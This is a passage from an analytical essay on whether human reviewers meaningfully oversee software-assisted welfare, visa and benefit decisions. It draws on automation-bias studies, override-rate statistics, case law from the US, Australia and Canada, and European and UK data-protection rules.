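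### When staff doubt the result but leave it alone

A reviewer who finds a discrepancy may still do nothing about it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. People in the third profile, about 30%, could get very little. Staff could override the profile the system assigned, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

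Trust in the system does not fully explain why staff so rarely overrode its results. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that an official evaluation found that 44% of staff considered the system useless for their everyday work, although AlgorithmWatch attributes the figure to local job centres, not individual staff. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to investigate why critical staff rarely overrode the results. It found that policy and management played a part, and that some staff worked around the system without openly correcting it.

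*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later paper on the same system, argues that research has focused too much on the limits of human attention. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as four types of factor that shape oversight by frontline welfare staff. Training caseworkers to resist automation bias, for instance, won't help much if they already distrust the output but expect trouble for changing it.

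*Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and used more information, which reduced automation bias. The paper suggests that direct contact with the people affected might have a similar effect. But much depends on what officials have to justify. If an agency asks for reasons only when they depart from the software, accepting its output becomes the safe choice, as it seems to have been in Poland. Requiring caseworkers to also justify refusals that the file contradicts would attach some risk to accepting a bad draft.

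The design of the tool can affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen listed six possible actions each time, and participants could select six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. The system greyed out the rest as unsafe. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The last flight ended in a crash whatever they did, so that everyone experienced a failure.

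Participants with a single available action made better and faster decisions, but felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was probably because rejection didn't solve the problem and so wasn't much of a choice.

A caseworker who receives one finished draft to approve or reject is in a roughly similar position. Rejecting the draft means writing another, which the caseworker may not have time to do. The comparison is limited because the participants were lay people, nobody could get hurt and the restrictions always left the correct action available until the last flight. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, not how thoroughly they checked. It gives a reason to worry that approving a single draft weakens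 the sense of responsibility that encourages checking, but it doesn't test whether that happens.

### What an override rate leaves out

Agencies often record how many of the software's outputs their staff change, but this number is not proof of oversight. The rate may be low because the software is good or because nobody is reading, and it may be high because staff are catching errors or creating them. Three offices that each review 1,000 summaries and change 19 may therefore differ in how well they review.

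| | Flawed summaries | Flawed ones corrected | Sound ones wrongly changed | Override rate | Flawed ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1.9% | 1 |
| Office B | 90 | 19 | 0 | 1.9% | 71 |
| Office C | 90 | 2 | 17 | 1.9% | 88 |

Office A has excellent oversight, Office B is the example from the beginning of this section, and Office C's reviewers do more harm than good. The only way to distinguish these offices is to check the summaries against the original files.

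The Polish system shows another way the override rate can mislead. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. Staff also recorded what people said by choosing from set answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who chose an answer with the profile in mind could change the result without pressing the button to refuse it. An override rate of under 1% would then underestimate how much staff influenced the outcome, and it would not show whether their influence made the outcome more accurate or fair.

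High override rates can be a bad sign too. Green describes US judges who often override a tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which has led to more detention than the tool recommended. In several studies, judges' overrides also introduced new bias, because they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is often used to reassure people without evidence that the human has any effect. They cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. The combination did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

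This is a demanding comparison, because an official using software can do worse than the software alone and still do better than an official working alone, as most groups did in the SNAP chatbot experiment. But it fits Huq's concern that reviewers also change correct decisions. That concern becomes more serious as software improves, so a review process that helped with an earlier model may not help with a better one.

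### Whether officials keep the ability to check

Checking a summary takes much the same skill as writing one. The caseworker has to know which facts the household rule makes relevant, and people usually learn that by reading a lot of files. If software reads most of the files, caseworkers may gradually lose the skill they need to oversee it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, mainly using examples from industrial process control. Automation leaves operators to handle the difficult and unusual situations, but takes away the daily practice that prepared them to do so.

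In the example of 1,000 files, if a loss of skill cut reviewers' chance of noticing a flaw from 80% to 40%, they would correct about 10 of the 90 flawed summaries instead of 19. The override rate would also fall, from 1.9% to about 1%. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that the software had improved and give caseworkers even less time to read.

The evidence that people lose skills they rarely practise comes mostly from other kinds of work. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. This is worrying for casework, which consists almost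 entirely of mental tasks. But the study was small, and it didn't follow the pilots over time to measure how much skill they had lost.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. But this wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also quite different from working out what is missing from a summary of an interview.

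Neither study involved officials who read case files, so it is uncertain how quickly a caseworker's skill would fade, or whether occasional practice would preserve it. Someone who has interviewed applicants for 15 years probably won't forget what makes a household after a few months of using summaries. Many caseworkers might even read difficult files better if software saved them time on the easy ones.

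It is less clear that new staff can catch the software's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who started after the tool arrived would do as well as those who had learned to interpret the raw data without it, but they couldn't tell from their study. A recruit whose first thousand cases all come with a summary may never learn what a good summary should contain.

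## How courts treat officials who rely on summaries made by others

A caseworker who signs Ms A's refusal without opening her interview notes may be acting unlawfully as well as carelessly. Courts faced this problem before software could write summaries, because ministers and heads of departments have long decided cases using summaries prepared by their staff. The leading cases come from the United States, Australia and Canada and concern different statutes, so none of them would settle a SNAP claim. But they show how much of the reading judges let officials leave to others, and how hard it can be to prove that an official left too much.

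### The Secretary of Agriculture and the stockyards

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed an order that recited his "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies said he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their briefs, and knew only what his employees had told him without the agencies present.

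The lower court struck out these allegations without testing them. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the agencies were entitled to prove them. The order stated that the Secretary had considered the record, but that couldn't settle the question. If it could, officials would be able to meet the law's conditions "by mere assertion". Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". He meant that the official must consider the evidence and arguments, which can be done from a written record. An examiner could take testimony and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the person making the decision had to appraise the evidence that justified the decision.

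The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the Secretary could have delegated the whole task to an assistant. If he could, the assistant would have had to make the order as well as conduct the hearing. So under that statute, whoever signed the order had to understand the case, even if a clerk already did.

When the case went back to the lower court, the Secretary and several of his assistants testified. By the U.S. Supreme Court's later account, he had dipped into the bulky record and read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court declared his order void because he had adopted findings drafted by the officials who had argued the government's side, and the agencies had had no chance to see and answer them. The amount he had read was not the ground for the decision. A UK asylum applicant also can't answer a summary she never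 sees, although the summary isn't supposed to argue for one side.

The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, and the agencies questioned him in court about how he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how they reached a judgment, and the Court thought administrators deserved the same respect. The record had 1,340 printed pages plus thousands of pages of exhibits, and the Secretary's testimony showed that he had dealt with it much as judges do.

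After 1941, an American official still had to consider the evidence, but people who doubted that the official had done so could rarely question them about it. There was good reason for this limit, since every losing party would otherwise want to question the official. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed exceptions. Formal written findings protect an official from questions about what they read unless the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. If there are no findings, questioning may be the only way to learn why the official decided as they did.

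### Three Australian ministers

Australian judges have been more willing to examine what reached the decision-maker. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986) concerned land in the Northern Territory that a commissioner had recommended granting to its traditional Aboriginal owners. The minister had to consider how a grant would affect others, including a mining company with an interest in a uranium deposit there. The commissioner's report was misleading about where the deposit lay, partly because the company had been guarded about its location. The company later wrote to the government to correct this, but the department left the correction out of its brief to the minister who made the final decision.

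The High Court held that the minister's decision was invalid, even though he had acted in good faith and his department had the company's letters on file. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister can't read everything and may rely on a departmental summary, which can omit facts that are "insignificant or insubstantial". But a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact has failed to consider that fact.

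This reasoning applies whether a person or a program left the fact out. If Australian law applied to Ms A, it would be dangerous for an agency to rely on the line "lives and eats with family", because it omits her statement that she cooks for herself most days, which is plainly material under the household test. The same omission would be harmless in a file about her bus pass, so a court can decide whether a summary is good enough only by reading it with the legal rule in mind.

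In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court reviewed a decision by Robert Tickner, Australia's minister for Aboriginal affairs, to ban building a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. The law required him to consider the representations that people had made about the site. Some were in sealed envelopes because they described beliefs that Aboriginal women said only women should read about, so Tickner had a woman on his staff read them. The court held that he had not considered them himself, as the law required. Chief Justice Black said that considering a representation required an "active intellectual process" directed at it. Staff could help a minister with a large volume of papers, but he had to know what was in the representations.

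Ministers don't always have to read the original documents. In *Minister for Immigration v McQueen* (2024), the High Court held that a minister deciding personally whether to restore a cancelled visa could rely on a departmental summary of what the visa holder had written. Ministers therefore have less to read, but their decisions depend more on the summary. Under *Peko-Wallsend*, if the summary leaves out something material and the minister reads nothing else, the minister hasn't considered it.

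In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), the minister had cancelled two men's visas after having the papers, which ran to hundreds of pages across the two cases, for at most 43 minutes. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 10,300 words in that time, or perhaps 35 pages, with no time left to think. The Federal Court inferred from the short time available that the minister could not have given the cases the consideration the law required, and set the cancellations aside.

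Of these rulings, this one comes closest to addressing bulk approval. The court did not set a minimum time, and 20 minutes might be ample for a short file. But after this ruling, records of when an official opened a file and when they approved the draft could decide a case. The High Court has since warned, in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), that judges should not use phrases like "active intellectual process" to redo the official's weighing of the evidence. A minister who has understood an argument may still give it little weight.

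### A letter its sender had not read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to decide whether the Australian Taxation Office had made a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the office about A$1,157,000, including about A$335,000 in interest, which he asked it to waive. After speaking to him and his accountant, a tax officer keyed some details into a template, and the system generated and sent a letter. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated interest charge, if Pintarich paid by the end of January 2015. Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow from his bank and paid on time.

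The officer had not read the letter. He thought the request to waive the interest was still open, and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. In May 2016 the tax office agreed to waive only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already made its decision in the letter.

All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would clear his debt, but two ruled for the tax office. In their view, a decision to waive the interest required both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody in the office had reached a conclusion about waiving the interest. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, and thought such cases would be rare.

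Justice Kerr dissented. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, gets back with the wrong words, and signs without checking. Nobody would deny that such a letter was a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown anything it had sent by pointing to what its officer had privately thought. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automate more work, and wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity and agrees with Kerr that the majority underestimated how often the problem would arise.

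The result is awkward for anyone who wants the law to require human thought, because the majority did require it, and this helped the agency avoid being bound by its own letter. If a system mistakenly told Ms A that she qualified for food assistance, an agency could use the same argument to deny that anyone had made a decision. If the system mistakenly refused her, she could use the argument too, but she would gain only the right to wait for a real decision.

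The majority's requirement is also easy to meet. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on a draft refusal has concluded that Ms A should be refused, even if they have read only the draft, whereas the tax officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. *Pintarich* would therefore probably not help her. Kerr's approach seems more useful because it separates two questions. The agency's letter counts as a decision if it looks like one and comes from someone with authority, and a court can then ask whether the official considered what the law required.

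### Chinook in the Canadian courts

Canadian judges have dealt with this second question in a series of cases about visa software. Canada's immigration department developed Chinook in 2018 to cope with a growing number of applications for temporary visas and permits. The tool, which is based on Microsoft Excel, takes applicants' data from the department's main case system and displays it in columns, such as age and marital status. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. Officers can open the original documents while using it. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, according to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026).

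When applicants challenge a visa refusal, the Federal Court of Canada follows the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in *Vavilov* (2019) and asks whether the decision is reasonable, not whether it would have granted the visa itself. For the decision to be reasonable, the officer's reasons have to make sense in light of the law and the main evidence.

In *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur who wanted to install lifts and escalators in Canada argued that AI had produced his refusal. Justice Brown replied that a visa officer had made the decision. He described Chinook's input as the work of artificial intelligence, contrary to the department's account, but thought the reasonableness of a decision did not depend on whether AI was used. To say otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance". The officer had found the entrepreneur's forecast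 of a first-year profit of more than $540,000 speculative, given no evidence of a single client, and the judge upheld the refusal.

The applicant in *Raja v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), who planned to open a Pakistani restaurant in a small Ontario town, argued that Chinook let officers process applications too quickly to assess them properly. Justice Ahmed dismissed the case because nothing linked the tool to any unfairness in this refusal. The officer had misread the file and wrongly stated that Raja was not listed as a director of his own company. The judge found this error too minor to overturn the refusal, since it was only one of several findings and the papers still didn't show how much of the company Raja owned.

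Two applicants did better in June 2023, both before Justice Grammond. In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an engineer wanted to study for an MBA. The officer's notes were mostly stock sentences that appeared to come from Chinook. Grammond said stock sentences were acceptable as long as the court could see that the officer had thought about the facts. The rest of the reasoning failed that test. The officer had counted Safarian's seven years in the same job against him, which the judge paraphrased as "why study further if you already have a job".

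*Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) followed five days later. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work in tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management so that she could run a resort on her family's land in northern Iran. The officer dismissed the course in three stock sentences, partly because it seemed redundant given her earlier studies and jobs. But she had studied engineering and business, and guiding tourists differs from running a hotel. Grammond thought a single sentence of explanation might have been enough. Instead, the officer seemed to have picked out a few facts and ticked the matching boxes, missing the point of her application.

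Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused the mistake, but he warned that a refusal may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application". Later commentators often repeat this warning.

*Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) contains the fullest discussion of Chinook. An Iranian woman who had run a production business before the pandemic wanted to study management so that she could start another. The officer refused her application because he or she saw no logical progression in this plan, although the woman's study plan explained it in detail. Justice Battista set the refusal aside for that reason, but rejected every argument about Chinook. The applicants had argued that when an officer uses the tool, he should drop the usual presumption that the officer considered all the evidence. He disagreed, because without the presumption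 officials would have to discuss every document in their reasons. He also thought applicants could overcome it fairly easily where the reasons left out important evidence.

In *Dhaliwal v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), Justice Grant took a similar view in a few paragraphs, saying that overlooking evidence makes a decision unreasonable "irrespective of whether" software assisted. But the applicant hadn't submitted any evidence about his family in India, so the officer hadn't overlooked any.

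In all six cases, the result depended on the officer's reasons and the evidence. This is close to Volokh's view that a decision should be judged by its output, and it also helps applicants. Khosravi won by comparing her study plan with the refusal, without having to learn how Chinook works or prove that anyone had misused it.

### Daily deletion

Someone who suspects that the tool itself distorted the decision is in a much worse position. Every day, the department deletes the material Chinook generates, including the spreadsheet the officer saw and any working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note". According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*, the court in an earlier case, *Ocran* (2022), left open whether the missing spreadsheets made the official record deficient.

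Battista held in *Mehrara* that the record was complete without the spreadsheet and the working notes, because the spreadsheet only rearranged data that the department kept elsewhere, and the officer's final reasons had replaced the passing thoughts in the notes. He was more concerned about risk indicators. A separate program searches incoming applications for patterns that resemble past fraud or other problems, and warnings based on these patterns can appear in Chinook after staff checks. None had appeared in this file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were. Battista said that the record might not be complete without an indicator if one had appeared in the case, and he suggested that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

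Applicants face a serious obstacle because *Raja* requires them to show how the tool affected their case, while the department destroys what they would need to show it. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, identifies the same difficulty and notes that broad challenges to automation have mostly failed. The applicants in *Mehrara* also calculated how little time the officer had to read their application, an argument similar to one that had succeeded in the Australian case *Carrascalao*. But the Australian court knew when the minister had received the papers and when he had finished with them. The Canadian applicants had only an estimate based on assumptions that the government disputed, and the judge called their concerns speculative.

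Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that a court case is a poor way to find out what software a department uses, and recommends freedom of information requests and new legislation. It connects *Mehrara* to the general rule that shields an official's deliberations from the courts, which resembles the American rule of 1941. That rule fits the working notes quite well, because an officer wrote them while thinking, but it fits an LLM's summary badly, because an official reads the summary before forming a view. In this respect the summary is like the departmental brief in *Peko-Wallsend*, which the Australian judges examined closely.

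Battista's reasoning wouldn't apply to an LLM summary, because he described Chinook "in its current iteration" as a tool that doesn't rework or characterise the evidence. An LLM that summarises an interview as "lives and eats with family" has reworked the evidence and characterised it.

### Engaging with what matters

The rulings differ, but they support a rough test: an official may rely on other people's reading but has to engage with the points that could change the outcome. The main evidence of that engagement is usually the official's reasons. If they don't respond to an important point, a court may conclude that the official never considered it. Other evidence can also show that a point was not considered, and most of it has a counterpart when software does the reading.

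| Case | What showed that the official had not considered the material | Counterpart when software summarises the file |
|---|---|---|
| *Peko-Wallsend* | The department's brief, compared with the company's letters | The stored summary, compared with the file |
| *Tickner* | The minister had left the envelopes to his staff | A log of the documents the official opened |
| *Carrascalao* | The minister had the papers for at most 43 minutes | The times at which the official opened the file and approved the draft |
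| *Khosravi* | The reasons did not respond to the study plan | The reasons, if the official wrote them |

The condition in the last row is a problem for the whole test. Khosravi won because her refusal was badly written. Three stock sentences that could have applied to thousands of applicants revealed that the officer had not engaged with her plan. A current LLM would almost certainly have mentioned her tourism career and the resort, and given a reason for finding the diploma unnecessary. A judge reading that refusal would have concluded that the officer had engaged with her plan, even if the officer had never opened it.

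Judged mainly by results, this could be a partial improvement. Khosravi would at least have received an answer to her argument, and if the answer was poor, a court could still say so. Judges can catch illogical reasons whoever drafted them, as Grammond did in *Safarian*. But the Canadian court defers to officers when it reviews how they weighed the evidence, and it presumes that they considered all of it. Both practices make sense if the officer did consider and weigh the evidence. If software weighed it and the officer merely approved the result, the court would be deferring to a judgement that no official had made. The US Supreme Court faced part of this problem in *Morgan* in 1936, when it refused to accept a statement in an order that someone had considered the record.

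The test also protects only people who can get to court. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (2025), a paper on an immigration law firm's website, argues that Chinook undermines individual assessment and that many applicants cannot afford a court challenge. The firm has an interest in the subject, but the point about cost is hard to dispute. Even a successful applicant usually gets only a fresh decision by another officer, and Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara did not win permits in court.

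### Software in the place of a clerk

Courts let officials rely on subordinates, so an agency could argue that courts should also let them rely on software. *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) might support this argument. In that case, the English Court of Appeal held that civil servants may decide matters in a minister's name, because no minister could handle everything personally. The court said that a minister who gave important work to someone unfit to do it would have to answer for that choice in Parliament. A minister could answer for choosing a bad program in the same way.

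But the civil servant in *Carltona* was an official who had thought about the case. Public servants hold an office with duties, and can face discipline for leaving a material letter out of a brief. A program has no duty to be candid, though an agency can stop using it. Its developers and the managers who bought it do have duties, but they have never seen Ms A's file and can't be said to have left her letter out.

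A summary made by software can be easier to check than one made by a clerk. Courts had to rely on testimony to learn what employees told the Secretary of Agriculture in the 1930s, and after 1941 they mostly couldn't question him. An agency can store the exact summary an official saw, along with the prompt and the model version, and if it keeps these records, anyone can compare the summary with the file years later. The stored summary is much better evidence than an explanation the model generates for leaving something out.

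The biggest difference between clerks and a program is scale. Suppose 5% of clerks habitually leave out how often a family eats together. In an office where 100 clerks share the work equally, this affects about 5% of the files where the fact matters. Now suppose the agency uses one program instead, and there is a 5% chance that it always leaves out this fact. The expected share of affected files is still 5%, but the program affects either none of these files or all of them.

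For *n* clerks who each have the habit with probability *p*, independently of one another, the standard deviation of the affected share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.05, this is about 2 percentage points for 100 clerks and about 22 for a single program. The agency that uses the program takes a much larger risk, even if the program is no worse than the average clerk. These numbers are invented, and real clerks are not fully independent, because they attend the same training and copy each other's templates.

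A shared habit is also harder to notice. An official who reads summaries by several clerks may see that only some mention how often the family eats together, and wonder why. If the same program writes every summary, the official may have nothing to compare. But once the agency finds the fault, one program is easier to correct than 100 clerks.

Courts are poorly equipped for errors of this kind because they usually set aside one decision at a time. If a judge found that a program had dropped a material fact from Ms A's file, other people's refusals would stand until those people challenged them or the agency reopened their cases. Robodebt shows that a test case can lead to repayments on a huge scale, but that scheme applied the same simple division to everyone, and lawyers could explain the fault in a sentence. An LLM, by contrast, might omit a fact when summarising one file and include the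 same kind of fact when summarising the next.

One response would be to shift the burden of proof to the agency. At present, a Canadian applicant has to overcome the presumption that the officer considered everything, and Battista saw no reason to change this for a tool that only displays data. The case for changing it is stronger when a program has rewritten the evidence. If the agency kept both the file and the summary, it could easily show the court that nothing material was missing. If it deleted the summary, the court could decline to presume that the officer had seen the whole case.

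## What the statutes count as human involvement

Courts examine what an official read only after somebody sues, but legislators can set conditions beforehand, and they have done so in different ways. Under European data protection law, an agency can avoid the rules on automated decisions by giving a person a real part in the decisions. The EU AI Act requires human oversight, so providing it does not exempt an agency from the Act. US federal law on SNAP specifies which employees may decide.

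To compare these laws, suppose that they all applied to Ms A, and that her caseworker read only the line "lives and eats with family". The caseworker thought about it for five minutes, concluded that Ms A belonged to her daughter's household and refused her claim without opening the interview notes. The software recommended no outcome, so the caseworker didn't rubber-stamp one, but they never learned that Ms A cooks for herself most days.

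### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or comparably serious consequences for them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public authorities, because a national parliament can use it to let an agency decide benefit claims automatically. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person plays a real part in the decision, which gives agencies a reason to overstate their officials' role.

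In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018. Under these guidelines, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, but not if someone reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account.

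Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider "all the relevant data". Ms A's caseworker has the authority and competence to grant her claim, but never opened the interview notes, which are plainly relevant. This requirement comes closer to the argument from interpretation than anything in Article 22 itself. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the agency could reply that the caseworker considered the notes in summarised form, as the Australian High Court allowed a minister to do in *McQueen*.

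The AEPD suggests assessing whether reviewers have the authority, training, independence and means, including time, to intervene. In its example, someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read 21 pages a minute, which is not feasible. An agency could address this by buying a tool that summarises each report in one page. The reviewer would then have almost five minutes per report, and the oversight would look feasible, although 99% of the pages would remain unread.

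### When a score became the decision

In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide which step of a process counts as the decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score. It gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

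In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

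This reasoning could quite easily apply to some extracted facts. When a tool enters "2" for Ms A's household size, that entry is a conclusion about her, and the benefit formula turns it into a payment of zero. A caseworker who signs the result has drawn on the "2" as strongly as any lender draws on a score. Her date of birth can also decide a claim, but copying it from an identity card is hard to describe as a decision about her.

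A summary is a harder case. "Lives and eats with family" describes Ms A without predicting her behaviour or proposing an outcome, and the caseworker had to take a further step to refuse her. Showing that the caseworker drew strongly on it would require evidence like the German court's finding. An agency could test this by giving officials the same files with different summaries. If they refused 90 of 100 claims when they read "lives and eats with family" and 15 of 100 when they read "lives with her daughter and cooks for herself", the choice of summary would largely determine the result.

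The gap that worried the judges is also smaller here. In their case, separate companies produced the score and made the loan decision. A benefits agency holds the file and the summary and makes the decision itself, so it can't send Ms A elsewhere for an explanation. It may still be unable to explain why the model left out her cooking, but she can get the original notes and point to the omission.

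Extending *SCHUFA* to anything an official relies on heavily would also cover machine translations. If Ms A's letter were in Polish, a caseworker who couldn't read Polish would depend entirely on a machine translation, but treating every translation as a decision would make Article 22 unworkable. It seems more sensible to treat an extracted value as the decision when the outcome follows from it automatically. When a caseworker relies on a summary, it is better to ask whether they considered the relevant data.

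### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively, as Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

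The UK now permits more automation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. An organisation can usually automate a significant decision if it informs the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. In the terms used earlier, the UK often accepts answering in place of doing or checking. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data such as health, religion and political opinion. Asylum and disability claims contain a lot of this data, so the definition of "meaningful" human involvement matters more for them.

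The ICO's main test is whether someone can exercise real influence over a decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it, or whether they apply the system's outcome without meaningfully considering if it was appropriate. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, gives the example of a hiring tool that rates candidates red, amber or green and shows their answers to the manager. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each one.

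The same process can therefore involve a person meaningfully for one applicant and not for another. Most of the employers in the ICO's study believed they were using the tools only to support decisions, but the ICO saw evidence that the tools often made the decisions. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

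The ICO also says that the people who design a scoring model don't provide the necessary human involvement. They do their work long before any decision is made, so they can't influence a particular outcome. Huq's suggestion that designers build their reasons into a system beforehand may still justify automation, but in the UK it won't make an automated decision count as a human one.

Ms A's caseworker falls between the ICO's two descriptions. The caseworker had real influence, since they could have granted the claim, and they didn't apply an automated outcome, because the summary contained none. The ICO would therefore probably find meaningful involvement, unless it treated the summary as having already settled the case. In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter goes through candidates' responses as well as their scores, and can see additional material such as CVs. This is much closer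 to reading the file, but the ICO doesn't make it a condition of meaningful involvement.

The ICO's detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is still a consultation draft. The ICO published it on 31 March, and it will inform a statutory code of practice. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO proposes to define "decision" broadly to include a "conclusion or outcome". A household size of 2 fits that description better than a sentence about where Ms A eats. Another firm, Edwin Coe, expected the final guidance later in 2026.

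### The Dutch regulator's questions

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) describes the reviewer's work in more detail. Its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) offers questions for organisations to ask about people, technology, process and governance. The AP stresses that the questions are not a checklist, because the answers depend on the context.

Several questions concern information the software lacks. The AP gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a human reviewer would notice that the worker had been at the dentist. The reviewer should therefore be able to add facts, correct data and sometimes contact the person. The AP warns that if the reviewer cannot do this, the decision may still count as solely automated.

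The AP asks whether reviewers "have more information at their disposal than the algorithm". Ms A's caseworker had less, because the program processed the interview notes and the letter while the caseworker saw one line. In the warehouse example, the algorithm is narrow and the person is well informed. The AP also asks whether reviewers who have less information can get access to it. Ms A's caseworker could have looked at the notes and the letter but didn't.

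The AP is more lenient towards summaries when it discusses timing. It considers human involvement less meaningful if a person only checks the algorithm's final output, because the decision has essentially been made by then. It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies data from which the reviewer draws a conclusion. Ms A's summary resembles the second, which would count in the agency's favour. But the software has already selected "eats with family" from her file, so the caseworker enters the process later than it appears.

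The document also covers the order in which reviewers see information, since people tend to stick with what they see first. The AP suggests testing whether there is enough room for human judgement by having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result. An agency could also plant misleading outputs and check whether reviewers detect them. This would measure whether reviewers open the source, which can't be determined from a signature or an override rate.

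All of this is advice. The AP took comments on it until 6 April 2025 and planned a revised version for later that year. The AP also cautions that human decisions aren't always better or more transparent than an algorithm's, and that human bias can be a reason to use an algorithm.

### Oversight as a duty in the AI Act

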